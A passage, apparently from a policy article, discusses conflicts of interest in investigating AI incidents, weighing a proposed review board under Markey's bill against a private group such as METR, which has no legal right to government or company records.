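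Markey's board would be outside CISA, though it would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department has the export role. The bill relies on a five-year term to shield the board from political pressure, but that may offer little protection after the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the president's power to dismiss agency members.

These conflicts are less serious when a review examines a company's mistakes. A government that buys from many suppliers is usually free to criticise one of them, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with Microsoft. The conflicts matter most when the government's own testing, purchasing or use of a model may have contributed to the incident. In that case a private group like METR might be the less conflicted investigator, provided it had not itself tested the model for the government. But METR would need access to the government's records as well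 as the company's, and it has no legal right to either.
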